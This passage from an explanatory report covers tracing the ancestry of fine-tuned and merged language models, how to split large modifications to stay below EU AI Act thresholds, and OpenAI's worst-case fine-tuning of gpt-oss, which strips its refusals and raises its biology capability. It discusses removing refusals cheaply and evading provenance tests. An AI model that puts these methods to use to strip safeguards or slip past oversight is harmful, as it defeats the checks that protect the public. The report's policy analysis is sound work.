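Suppose each model has only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0) and its children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the second child are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. To find the root of a whole family, the method computes these cosines from each model to every pair of the others, averages them for each model, and picks the model with the lowest average.

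Li and colleagues tested this method on 176 language models in 16 families. It put 95.3% of parent-and-child pairs in the right order with one witness, and 99.4% with all available witnesses. It found the root of 15 families, and a variant that compares only the main directions of change found all 16. The 2024 method ordered 74.4% of the same pairs correctly and found three roots. But the right answers came from Hugging Face's records, so these figures measure agreement with what uploaders declared.

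The method can get the order wrong when one fine-tune changed the weights much less than the witness did. If the two changes have a cosine of 0.05, for example, it fails once B's change is less than a tenth the size of the witness's. This is a realistic case for B because removing refusals can take very little training. The method is also worse at telling parents from siblings, with an accuracy of 82.4% when both kinds of pair count equally. Mistaking E for B's parent would make E look partly responsible for a model it had nothing to do with.

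### Finding the parents of a merge

C's model has two parents, which the witness method does not identify. Bin Adil and Aamir can sometimes identify them by taking the finished merge and the suspected parents and solving the merging formula for each parent's share. Their tool reads the weights at the same sampled positions in every model and finds the shares that reproduce the merge with the smallest error. If C merged the two in equal shares, both estimates should be near 0.5. A's weights must first be subtracted from all the others, because the models are otherwise so alike that many different mixtures would fit almost equally well. For one merge with a published recipe, the tool recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

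The tool reports a merge only if adding more parents removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. The margin is thin because the reduction is about 25% for an ordinary fine-tune with no merging and about 40% for a merge that someone fine-tuned afterwards. Even without a merge, an extra parent always improves the fit a little.

An investigator also has to choose the right models to test as possible parents. The tool's reference collection holds 37 foundation models, so it might well include A's but not small fine-tunes like B's and E's. If B has deleted its model and nobody kept a copy, the tool cannot identify B.

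In a broader test of parentage, Bin Adil and Aamir compared each of 15 models with eight possible ancestors. The tool found all 13 true pairs and raised no false alarms on the other 107. Because the sample was small, the real false-alarm rate could still be almost 3% and the real miss rate about 20%.

False alarms are a particular concern in tests of what a model descends from, because a wrong match amounts to an accusation. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which run from about 0.3 to 0.7. That comparison makes the number look suspicious, but no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

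### Testing with answers alone

If D offers the model only as a chatbot, outsiders cannot compare weights at all. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test descent from answers. The tester sends the suspect model $g$ and the possible parent $f$ the same $T$ short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word, and compares the first token of each answer. The similarity is the share of prompts on which the tokens match:

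$$\mu = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

The tester repeats the comparison with control models, which do similar work to $f$ but are not ancestors of $g$. The suspect $g$ counts as a descendant of $f$ only if it matches $f$ significantly more often than it matches any control.

Suppose D's model matches A's on 450 of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest of ten control models on 300. The gap is about seven standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. If D's model matched A's on only 320, the gap would be about one standard error and the test would be inconclusive. To allow for the ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next smallest below 0.05/9, and so on.

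The researchers tried this on 483 derived models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true parents, and 90–95% of the parents it named were right. More prompts found more true parents but also more false ones, because a very sensitive test also detects models that are merely alike. The controls matter even more than the number of prompts, since with four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the named parents were right on the more varied of the two test sets.

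Changing the prompt format can also make the test fail, even with no intent to evade it. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ran the test on 56 models. They sent each model prompts in its recommended format, so some received plain text and others a chat template. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When every model received plain text, the figure was 99%.

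One test of descent uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the possible parent model gets wrong in an unusual way. Shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared right answers, just as they are better evidence that one student copied from another. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave its parent's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 10. Overall, the test found 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

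That rate is low enough for checking a particular suspicion but too high for a search. Comparing D's chatbot with all 61,386 base models in the network that Wei and colleagues mapped would produce about 600 false matches. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the scores as the sole basis for attribution.

### Fingerprints placed by the developer

Before release, the first developer can also train its model to give a set answer to a secret prompt that nobody would send by accident. It can later test suspect models for this fingerprint by sending them the prompt. A match is strong evidence of descent, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to give that answer. The developer should be able to prove that it chose the prompt in advance, for instance by depositing it with a third party, because it could otherwise search afterwards for a prompt that both models happen to answer the same way.

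Whether a fingerprint survives later changes depends on its design. *KinGuard* (2026) reports a success rate near 100% after merging a fingerprinted Llama 2 model with one tuned for mathematics, while fingerprints from two older designs soon disappeared. Those from one of the older designs also disappeared entirely after ordinary fine-tuning. In *SIF* (2026), which tested a model that reads images as well as text, 89% of fingerprints still worked after 8-bit quantization but only 49% after 4-bit. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its fingerprints survived quantization and that most survived further fine-tuning. All three papers promote their own designs, so independent tests might be less favourable.

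A's fingerprint would appear in B's, C's and D's models, but it identifies only A, who was probably the easiest party to find anyway. B would have to add its own fingerprint to be traceable in the same way, and a modifier who expects to be blamed for harm will not add one.

| Method | After fine-tuning | After merging | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness model (Li and colleagues) | Right order for 95–99% of pairs | Usually places the merge below its root, without naming its parents | All 65 pairs right with 8-bit children and all witnesses; no 4-bit test |
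| Sampled weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) | All 13 documented parents found | Gives parents and proportions, if both parents are among the candidates | Close match for a 4-bit copy |
| First tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | 80–90% of parents found | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Multiple-choice mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | 88% of related pairs found, all kinds of change together | Included in the 88% | Included in the 88% |
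| Developer's fingerprint | From total loss to near-complete survival | From rapid loss to near-complete survival | In one design, 89% at 8 bits and 49% at 4 |

Heavy fine-tuning is harder for some methods to handle than the table suggests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based measures dropped clearly for some extensively fine-tuned models, while a measure based on the model's internal computation stayed close to 1. People can also weaken evidence of descent on purpose, and most of these tests assumed that nobody had tried. A failed match therefore does not prove that a model is independent.

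### What a family tree shows about A, B, C and D

Suppose investigators have a perfect family tree. It shows that D's file comes from C's merge, which is half B's model and half E's, and that both of those come from A's. They then know which versions to test and which accounts to contact. This helps because merged models are often more popular than their parents, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, so people may have heard of C's model but not B's or E's. B may still be anonymous, though, because the tree identifies only B's account.

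The tree does not show whose change caused the harm. It would look the same whether B removed the refusals, E did, or both did. It would also look the same if the two changes were dangerous only in combination, or if D's rounding made an already weak refusal fail. The proportions of the merge do not show the cause either. Even if C had taken 80% of the changes from E and 20% from B, B's changes could have been the ones that removed the refusals.

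Testers have to run the harmful requests on each model to find out whose changes made a difference. The tree helps because testers who know the merge proportions can rebuild C's merge without B's changes. They add half of E's changes to A's weights, then compress the result with D's tool. If the rebuilt model refuses the requests, B's changes made a difference. Anyone with A's and E's weights can make this model in minutes, even though nobody in the chain released it.

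Descent alone would be a poor test of responsibility, because it would make a developer answerable for every descendant of its model, from harmless translations to deliberate sabotage. It would be better to require everyone who publishes a modified model to name its parents. This rule needs no minimum size of change, because naming a parent is as easy after a tiny change as after a large one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that only about 7% of downloads are of models with two or more rounds of modification. For nearly all other downloads of a modified model, one correct entry would identify the base model.

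### When no weights pass from one model to the next

In the earlier example of secret distillation, S trained its model on answers from T's closed model. A family tree based on weights would correctly show S's model as the root of a new family, with no link to T.

Tests based on answers might do better, but there is little evidence. The test set that Zhang and colleagues used includes distilled models, but each started from an existing model's weights and counts as a descendant of that model, not of its teacher. For instance, a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers counts as Mistral's descendant. Even if S's model answered much like T's, S could say that both companies had trained on the same public text, or that T's answers were widely available on the web.

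Faults can pass from one model to another this way. Hong and colleagues describe an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 that repeated things Claude 3 had made up, because the company had accidentally included Claude 3's outputs in the training data. Anthropic had access to both models and the data, but outsiders investigating S would have to rely on T's account logs, S's data records or a witness from inside the company.

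This makes declared records most important when a developer has the most reason to falsify them. Hong and colleagues want transparency rules to cover upstream dependencies as well as training data, which would require S to list the models whose answers it used. Penalizing false entries would give S some reason to be truthful. But a truthful list would show only that T's answers were used to train the student model. To find out whether those answers supplied the dangerous ability, someone would have to train the student again without them, which could cost as much as the original training run.

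## Splitting a large change into small steps

Even a complete record of who changed a model does not show who is responsible if every change was small. A series of minor fine-tunes can turn a model that refuses nearly all dangerous requests into one that usually complies. *Splitting* means dividing one large change into steps that each stay below a threshold, whether on purpose or not.

### Three ways it can happen

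The simplest case is one modifier who takes many steps. Suppose a company retrains its customer-service model every month on recent conversations, using 3% of the base model's training compute each time. No single update approaches the EU's one-third threshold, but the updates add up to 36% after a year. This company may only want to keep its model current, while another might split its work to avoid legal duties. Hacker and Holweg write that companies will, and should, arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers.

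A rule also has to define a step. Every training run already consists of many small updates to the weights, so if each update counted separately, nobody would ever make a large change. The sensible choice is to count only the versions that a modifier publishes or passes to someone else. That still leaves room for evasion. If B has finished a fine-tune that removes the refusals from A's model, B can publish a series of versions in between:

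$$W_t = W_A + t\,(W_B - W_A), \qquad t = 0.1,\ 0.2,\ \dots,\ 1$$

Here $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the weights of A's model and of B's finished fine-tune. Computing each version takes a few operations per weight and no further training. If most of the change in behaviour happens between two versions, B can add more versions between them.

The steps may instead come from parties with no connection to each other. A translator fine-tunes a model, a game studio builds on the translator's version, and a hospital builds on the studio's. Each accidentally weakens the model's refusals a little. Unlike Parfit's torturers, they have no common project, and the translator cannot know what the other two will do.

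Several parties may also coordinate. A company could divide a retraining among three contractors or subsidiaries. Volunteers on a forum could work towards an uncensored model with nobody in charge. An investigator with only the files could not tell such a group from the translator, the studio and the hospital.

### Three conditions that cannot all hold

A lawmaker might want a rule for modifiers to meet three conditions:

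- The small-step exemption: a modifier whose change is no larger than a set size never becomes responsible. The size of a change is its distance from the *reference model*, the model against which the rule measures it.
- The parent-only comparison: the reference model is always the immediate parent, meaning the version that the modifier started from.
- The total-change guarantee: if the final model differs from the base model by more than a set amount, at least one modifier is responsible.

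No rule can meet all three conditions, although each is attractive. The exemption spares hobbyists, the parent-only comparison requires just two models, and the guarantee protects the public from large changes that nobody has checked.

Suppose a rule exempts anyone who changes a model by at most 0.1, on some scale, from the version they received. The rule also guarantees that someone is responsible if the total change exceeds 1. If eleven modifiers in a row each move the model by 0.1 in the same direction, all eleven are exempt. But the total change is 1.1, so at least one of them must be responsible, which is a contradiction.

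The same proof works for any numbers. If the rule exempts changes up to $\varepsilon$ and the guarantee begins above $T$, a chain of $n$ steps of size $\varepsilon$ breaks the rule as soon as

$$n\varepsilon > T, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > \frac{T}{\varepsilon}$$

Lowering the exemption from 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't remove the contradiction. It only means that the chain needs 1,001 steps instead of eleven.

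The proof assumes that someone can make a large change in small steps. This is obvious for compute, because a modifier can stop training at any point and publish the result. It is nearly always true for behaviour, because a model's output probabilities change smoothly as its weights move from $W_A$ to $W_B$. The answer to a single request can switch suddenly from refusal to compliance, but different requests usually switch at different points, so the refusal rate on a large test can still fall gradually. The contradiction also requires only that one chain of small steps be possible.

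The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing nearly all of them does. That puzzle arises partly because "heap" is a vague word. More precise definitions wouldn't solve the problem for lawmakers, because the example of the eleven modifiers leads to a contradiction even though every number in it is exact.

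### What it costs to give up each condition

Without the small-step exemption, a modifier could be responsible for any change, however small. If modifiers then had all the duties of a provider, even someone who only rounded a model's weights would need a copyright policy. Williams and colleagues doubt that one set of rules could suit all modifiers.

The burden is much lighter if the duties that apply to every modifier are small, such as naming the parent model and running a short refusal test. A modifier then gains nothing by splitting a change, because publishing ten versions means running ten tests. A published series of results would reveal a gradual decline in refusals, though the tests alone would not stop it.

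A rule can also depend on something other than the size of the change, such as whose name is on the model. Hacker and Holweg would treat a company that puts its own name or trademark on a general-purpose model as its provider, by analogy with the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems. Splitting the technical work into small steps would not help such a company avoid the rule. But they point out that it could easily do so by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT".

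Testers can detect gradual changes much more easily if they compare each model with the base model or some other fixed point, instead of only with its parent. In the earlier example of a thousand tiny steps, they would need more than 900,000 answers from each model to detect a single step. To detect the whole rise in harmful answers, from 2% to 60%, they could ask the base model and the final model 20 questions each and expect about 0 harmful answers from the base model and 12 from the final model.

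The drawback is that a modifier may become responsible for changes that other people made. If the translator and the studio have already weakened most of the refusals, the hospital could exceed the limit by fixing a few spelling mistakes. It would also need to know which model the chain started from, and many uploaders don't record this. Williams and colleagues warn that modifiers who lack enough information about the underlying model may be unable to identify the risks of their own changes.

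Once a model is over the limit, anyone who modifies it later will probably be over it too. Resetting the reference model would solve this. When a modifier has tested the whole model and accepted the duties, that version becomes the new reference model, and later modifiers are responsible only for moving too far from it. The reset should depend on a competent test, since otherwise a group could have one member run a sham test whenever the total came close to the limit.

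Giving up the total-change guarantee is the easiest option for a regulator because it requires no new rule. Some large changes would then leave no modifier with any duties. Either the first developer would remain responsible for a model it may never have seen, or nobody would be responsible. Courts could still award compensation after harm, but nobody would have had to test the modified model beforehand. The people with the most to hide could also exploit this gap most easily.

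For dangerous capabilities, the requirement to compare each model only with its parent seems the best condition to give up. The comparison is convenient, but the public has no particular interest in how far a model is from its parent. Victims of a cyberattack care about what the final model can do and whether anyone checked it.

### Splitting compute

In a compute-fraction test, the choice of reference model affects how much training compute each modifier can use. Suppose three modifiers in a row each use 33% of the reference model's training compute, just under a third. If the reference model is the immediate parent, each modifier uses more compute than the one before, because the parent's total includes all earlier training. If it is the base model, each uses the same amount. The table gives all figures as multiples of the base model's compute.

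| Modifier | 33% of the parent's compute | Total so far | 33% of the base model's compute | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Second | 0.44 | 1.77 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| Third | 0.58 | 2.35 | 0.33 | 1.99 |

If each party's compute is measured against the model it started from, three modifiers can bring the total to $1.33^3 \approx 2.35$ times the original compute without any of them passing one third. For A's model, they would together train on about 20 trillion tokens, 5 trillion more than A did. If each party's compute is instead measured separately against the base model, the total can reach $1 + 3 \times 0.33 = 1.99$ times the original, again with nobody over the threshold.

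Changing the reference model therefore slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The difference becomes much larger in a long chain. Ten steps of 33%, each measured against the parent, would push A's model past the systemic-risk level of $10^{25}$ FLOP. It would take 40 steps if each were measured against A's model.

To prevent splitting, a regulator has to add up the compute used in each step. The total is then 33% of the original compute after one modifier, 66% after two and 99% after three, so the second modifier crosses the threshold.

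A fixed FLOP limit means that splitting a change takes more steps for larger models, because the limit does not grow with the model. The April 2025 draft of the EU guidelines would have set this limit at about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for modifying a model without systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Doubling the compute in A's model would have taken more than 200 steps below that limit. Under the final rule, it takes three steps if each is measured against the parent model, or four if each is measured against the base model.

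Only well-funded companies could afford any of these chains. Adding up the steps closes a loophole for heavy retraining, but it doesn't address cheap changes like B's, which were always far below the threshold.

### The "original model" in a chain

It is unclear which of these totals the EU allows. The European Commission compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used for "the original model", and its section on modifiers has no example with more than one modifier. For the hospital, "the original model" could mean the base model or the game studio's version.

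The Commission's wording slightly favours treating the base model as the original, because it refers to the provider of the original model, and the studio would not be a provider if it had used less than a third of the original compute. On this reading, the original model is the most recent one whose developer counts as a provider. If the studio had crossed the threshold, its version would be the original model for the hospital. This would resemble the reset described above, except that the studio might not have tested for dangerous capabilities.

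Even if the original model is the base model, the Commission might count each modification separately. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's changes over time add up towards the one-third threshold. Orrick advises modifiers to track their changes anyway, because the Act makes providers responsible over a model's life cycle and counts cumulative compute when classifying models. This advice is sensible for the company with the monthly updates, because its twelfth update would take its cumulative total past the threshold, from 33% to 36%.

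Orrick's question concerns a single modifier. Combining the compute used by unconnected modifiers would be a bolder interpretation, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances. The AI Office has since published further answers on how duties may shift with the level of modification and with control over the resulting system. CADE's account of them, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, mentions no rule for repeated changes.

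### Splitting a change in behaviour

Distances between capability profiles can add up in the same way. Suppose a modifier becomes responsible when the L1 distance, the sum of the changes in all domains, is more than 1. Three modifiers each raise a model's level in one domain by 0.9. Each version is 0.9 from its parent, but the last is 2.7 from the base model.

If regulators use the base model as the reference, the second modifier is over the limit at 1.8 and the third at 2.7. Regulators can compare each party's compute with the base model's separately, but when testers compare the third model's behaviour with the base model's, the result includes what the first two modifiers did. To measure the third party's change alone against the base model, testers would have to apply it to the base model and test the result. That could miss a danger that arises only in combination with the earlier changes.

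Later modifiers may also undo earlier changes. In this example, four modifiers each change one domain by 0.9, and the last two reverse the changes made by the first two.

| Modifier's change | Distance from parent | Distance from base model | Sum of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises domain 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Raises domain 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lowers domain 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Lowers domain 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 |

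The final model has the same profile as the base model, although the steps add up to 3.6. A rule based on that sum would count repairs as further damage. If the studio weakened a model's refusals and the hospital restored them, the hospital would add as much to the total as the studio did. Comparing each version with the base model avoids this, and only the second modifier exceeds the limit.

The sum is still useful, because it can never be smaller than the distance between the first and last models. If every modifier published the distance between its model and the parent model, and the sum was 0.6, nobody would need to test the whole chain against a limit of 1. If the sum was 3.6, someone should compare the latest version with the base model before drawing any conclusion.

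Reversing a score is easier than reversing everything that earlier training did, so a distance of zero doesn't prove that the model is back to normal. The repaired GPT-4o, for example, still misbehaved when it was given instructions about coding.

Splitting is also a good reason to prefer the L1 distance, as Pacchiardi and colleagues do. L-infinity counts only the largest change in any one domain, so four modifiers could each raise a different domain by 0.9 and the final model would still be only 0.9 from the base model. A group could therefore stay under a limit of 1 even if regulators always measured from the base model.

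For hazardous capabilities, limiting the score itself is simpler. If a rule let each modifier raise the rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points over the parent, six modifiers could raise the rate from 2% to 60% in steps of 9.7 points. A limit of 12% for any version, 10 points above the base model's rate, would stop the chain at the second step.

### Who bears the duties when steps add up

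Suppose three unconnected modifiers use 20%, 13% and 1% of the base model's compute. Together they use 34%, just over a third. A rule that adds up the steps must still specify who has to document and test the model.

The duties could fall on the party that crosses the line, which here is the one that used 1%. This rule is easy to apply if the earlier parties have published their compute, and it places the duties on someone who has the latest version and can test it before release. But the other two parties did almost all the training and would have no duties. A small modifier might also avoid any model close to the limit. That would have some benefit, because the party that used 13% would then have a reason to test its version and reset the count so that others would keep building on it.

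The parties could instead share the duties in proportion to their compute, at 59%, 38% and 3%. Costs can be divided this way, but nobody can usefully do 3% of a safety test. The first two modifiers would also acquire duties because of what a stranger did after they had released their models. And the shares might have little to do with the danger, since the smallest fine-tune could be the one that removed the model's refusals.

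If the parties coordinated, the obvious party to hold responsible is whoever organised the work. The European Commission already does this for new models. When a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it and then puts the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself. Applying the same rule to modifications would stop a company from avoiding responsibility by dividing a retraining among three contractors. It would do little about the volunteers on the forum, who as a group have no coordinator, bank account or address.

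The answer differs across the three situations. If one modifier makes all the steps, they should be counted together. If a group coordinates its changes, the coordinator should be responsible for all of them. If the modifiers are unconnected, the only practical option is to give the duty to test to the party that crosses the line, because only that party has the model that needs testing. This doesn't imply that it should also take the blame for what the others did.

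### How other laws deal with splitting

Lawmakers have dealt with splitting in many other fields, and their rules differ mainly in what connects the small acts.

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A bank must add up separate deposits if it knows that they are by or for the same person and come to more than $10,000 in one business day. Breaking up transactions to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring. The offence covers deposits on different days and at different banks, as well as people who help, and it applies even if the depositor earned the money honestly. In 1994 the Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to avoid the report.

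A similar offence would cover B if B published ten intermediate versions only to stay below a limit. It would not apply to the translator, the studio or the hospital, because they were not trying to avoid anything. It might also fail against a company that updates its model monthly, because regular retraining has an obvious innocent explanation.

If the same buyer and seller make two or more deals for parts of a business within two years, EU merger law treats them as one acquisition on the date of the last deal, regardless of intent. The combined size determines whether the companies must notify the Commission. Regulators could apply a similar rule to one modifier's changes to the same base model. A company that used 3% of the original compute each month would pass the one-third threshold in the twelfth month, while one that used 1% a month would reach only 24% in two years and stay exempt.

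Under Britain's Takeover Code, anyone who acquires shares carrying 30% of the votes in a company normally has to offer to buy the rest. The 30% includes shares held by people acting in concert with the buyer, even if they have only an informal understanding. The main responsibility for making the offer normally falls on whoever made the purchase that brought the total to 30%, but it can pass to the principal members of the group. This rule would work well for people who coordinate their changes to a model, including the volunteers if someone could prove that they had an understanding.

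Environmental law goes further, because it also takes account of other people's projects. EU countries must assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which had exempted peat extraction, forestry and other kinds of project below certain sizes. A country may not set its thresholds so that all projects of one kind escape assessment when, taken together, they are likely to have significant effects. Authorities deciding whether a project needs an assessment must now also consider its effects in combination with other existing or approved projects. A company planning the tenth small quarry in a valley may therefore need an assessment because of the nine that others own.

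The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, uses a fixed reference point. A manufacturer can make small changes to a cleared device without a new submission, but must file one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In its guidance, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the most recently cleared version, rather than with the version just before it, and to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since that clearance. In separate guidance, it tells firms that service or alter other companies' devices to consider their activities both individually and cumulatively.

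The EU may adopt something similar for high-risk AI systems. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It adds that the benefits would have to be weighed against the extra work for companies. A general-purpose model has no such assessment, so a regulator would first have to choose a reference point for comparison.

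The rules on structuring, mergers and takeovers do not carry over to unconnected modifiers, because each requires a common purpose, the same parties or an understanding between them. The device rule carries over in part. A hospital could compare its version with the last properly tested version, even if five unconnected parties had changed the model since.

In principle, the environmental rule carries over best, but it relies on permits and records that AI regulation lacks. A quarry needs permission before anyone digs, and the authority can see the other quarries on a map. Nobody needs permission to fine-tune a published model, and the closest thing to a record of modifications is an optional field on Hugging Face. The Irish case is still useful without permits or records. The Court blamed Ireland for the thresholds it had set, not the people who had each cut a little peat. Similarly, if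 thousands of exempt modifications together make dangerous models common, the regulator should change the exemption.

The table compares how the approaches cope with the three kinds of splitting.

| Approach | One modifier, many steps | Unconnected modifiers | Coordinated modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-fraction test | Works for heavy retraining if the modifier's steps count together; fails if each counts alone | Fails unless the rule adds up different parties' compute | Works for heavy retraining if the group counts as one modifier and someone can prove coordination |
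| Summed-compute test | Splitting does not change the total | The total is right, but the duties may fall on someone who added very little | The total is right, and the duties can go to the coordinator |
| Behavioural-change test | Works against the base model or the last tested version; fails against the parent | Reveals the total change, but separating the parties' shares takes further tests | Reveals the total change, which can count against the whole group |
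| Provenance | Links the versions, unless the modifier hides behind several accounts | Identifies the accounts if every parent is known, but not whose change mattered | Shows the order of the changes, but not that the parties had an agreement |

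## What the first developer still owes

In a long chain of small changes, every modifier may be exempt, which leaves the duties with the first developer or with nobody. Leaving them with the first developer is defensible because it is one party instead of thousands, knows the model best, and can often prevent harm with the least effort.

### The cheapest way to prevent harm

Under the economic view of liability, a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A measure that the first developer pays for once can protect every later version, while $n$ modifiers would each have to pay for their own. If both approaches prevent the same harm, the first developer should act when

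$$c_F < n\,c_M$$

where $c_F$ is the first developer's cost and $c_M$ is the cost to each modifier.

If removing hazardous training data costs a first developer €1 million and a refusal test costs each modifier €20, testing the 134,553 recorded derivatives of Qwen would cost €2.7 million. Alibaba could remove the data for less. Testing the 147 models derived from IBM's Granite 3.1 would cost less than €3,000. A first developer has to decide whether to remove the data before release, when it can only guess how popular its model will be.

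The two measures also prevent different harms. A refusal test helps a modifier who weakened the refusals by accident, but someone who removed them on purpose will ignore the result. B can prevent deliberate removal most easily, by not doing it. The argument for placing a duty on A in that case is therefore that the authorities can find A but may never find B.

First developers are far fewer than the organisations that use or modify their models, and the most important ones generally have money and staff. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

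The premise about knowledge is only partly true, because A knows what data its model was trained on and how it performed in tests, but B knows what is in its own data and what the new model is for. Williams and colleagues doubt that a first developer could predict every risky modification.

Whether A can easily prevent harm depends mostly on whether it has published the weights, because publishing them gives up control over later changes. A can still publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the correction helps only where modifiers adopt it.

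| Measure | Model that A hosts | Weights that A has published |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Possible | Possible |
| Leaving out hazardous data | Possible | Possible |
| Screening modifiers' data | Possible | Impossible |
| Correcting a fault later | Reaches every user | Reaches only those who switch |
| Enforcing terms of use | A can close the account | A has to find the modifier first |

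So the argument supports heavy duties on A before it publishes weights and light ones afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar view, on the grounds that nobody can reverse the release.

### Three policies for later modifications

Williams and colleagues compare three policies. One is to regulate modifiers directly. A government could then act against the person who made a dangerous change, but it would have to supervise a huge and varied group, and compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms.

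A government could instead make first developers responsible for reducing the risks of later modification. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but the regulator could not act against B. First developers might also protect themselves by forbidding useful changes. Unless the rule covered related companies, a first developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself.

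The third policy adds no new duties and relies on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law of compensation for harm. This is the least burdensome option, but guidance is easy to ignore and courts act only after someone has been hurt.

They recommend that governments issue guidance now and watch for harm from modified models. When governments regulate first developers, they should require those developers to work out which modifications would raise risk to an unacceptable level and to guard against them where feasible. If these measures prove insufficient, governments should also regulate some modifiers.

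### Choosing which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues say a good criterion for deciding which modifiers to cover should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. They sort the candidate criteria into five groups, each with a weakness.

| What the criterion describes | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier | Number of employees | Says little about risk |
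| The modification | Compute used | Misses cheap removal of safeguards |
| The modified model | Marked improvement on benchmarks | Known only after the change, and requires testing |
| The original model | Its training compute | Ignores what the modifier did |
| The first developer | Whether it permits large modifications | Encourages it to forbid them |

Their own sketch combines several of these. It would cover a modifier only if the original model was already regulated. The modifier must also have either significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had another reason to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the first developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. Covered modifiers would register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced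 it.

This would cover a B who deliberately removed the refusals from a regulated model, however little compute that took. It would probably miss a B who weakened them by accident and never checked, because that B didn't know about the change and had little reason to suspect it. A modifier could therefore stay outside the rules by not testing. Requiring every modifier to run a short refusal test would prevent this.

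The first condition matters even more in the four-party example. If the rules covered only models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, A's model would be far too small, and B could remove every refusal without the rules applying to B.

Williams and colleagues also look at how other industries handle modifications. In aviation, a company changing a certified aircraft, for instance by fitting fuel-saving wingtips, needs a supplemental type certificate. It must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with the new part, and an extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. The modifier must do the testing, but this depends on the manufacturer having certified the original design. For AI models, this suggests that A's first duty is to produce test results that later modifiers can measure their changes against.

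### Testing the model as an attacker would change it

Those results are of limited use if A tests only the version it plans to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published the model's weights in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

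The researchers first removed the refusals by rewarding the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist questions, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and practice searching the web. They also trained it in hacking, using 264 exercises from security competitions.

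The biology training made a large difference. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this. But the modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. On a set of outside tests, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open model R1 with web access.

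The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had not been refusing these tasks, and that it failed mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its own "High" danger level, so these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The researchers list several ways a real attacker might do better, such as using more data or more elaborate tools, or training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. A test before release also cannot include methods invented later, when the weights will still be available.

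Wallace and colleagues give most weight to how much gpt-oss adds to the danger from existing models, but they recognise that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. This is the same problem as splitting, except that first developers take the small steps. The remedy is also to compare each release with a fixed level of danger as well as with its latest rivals.

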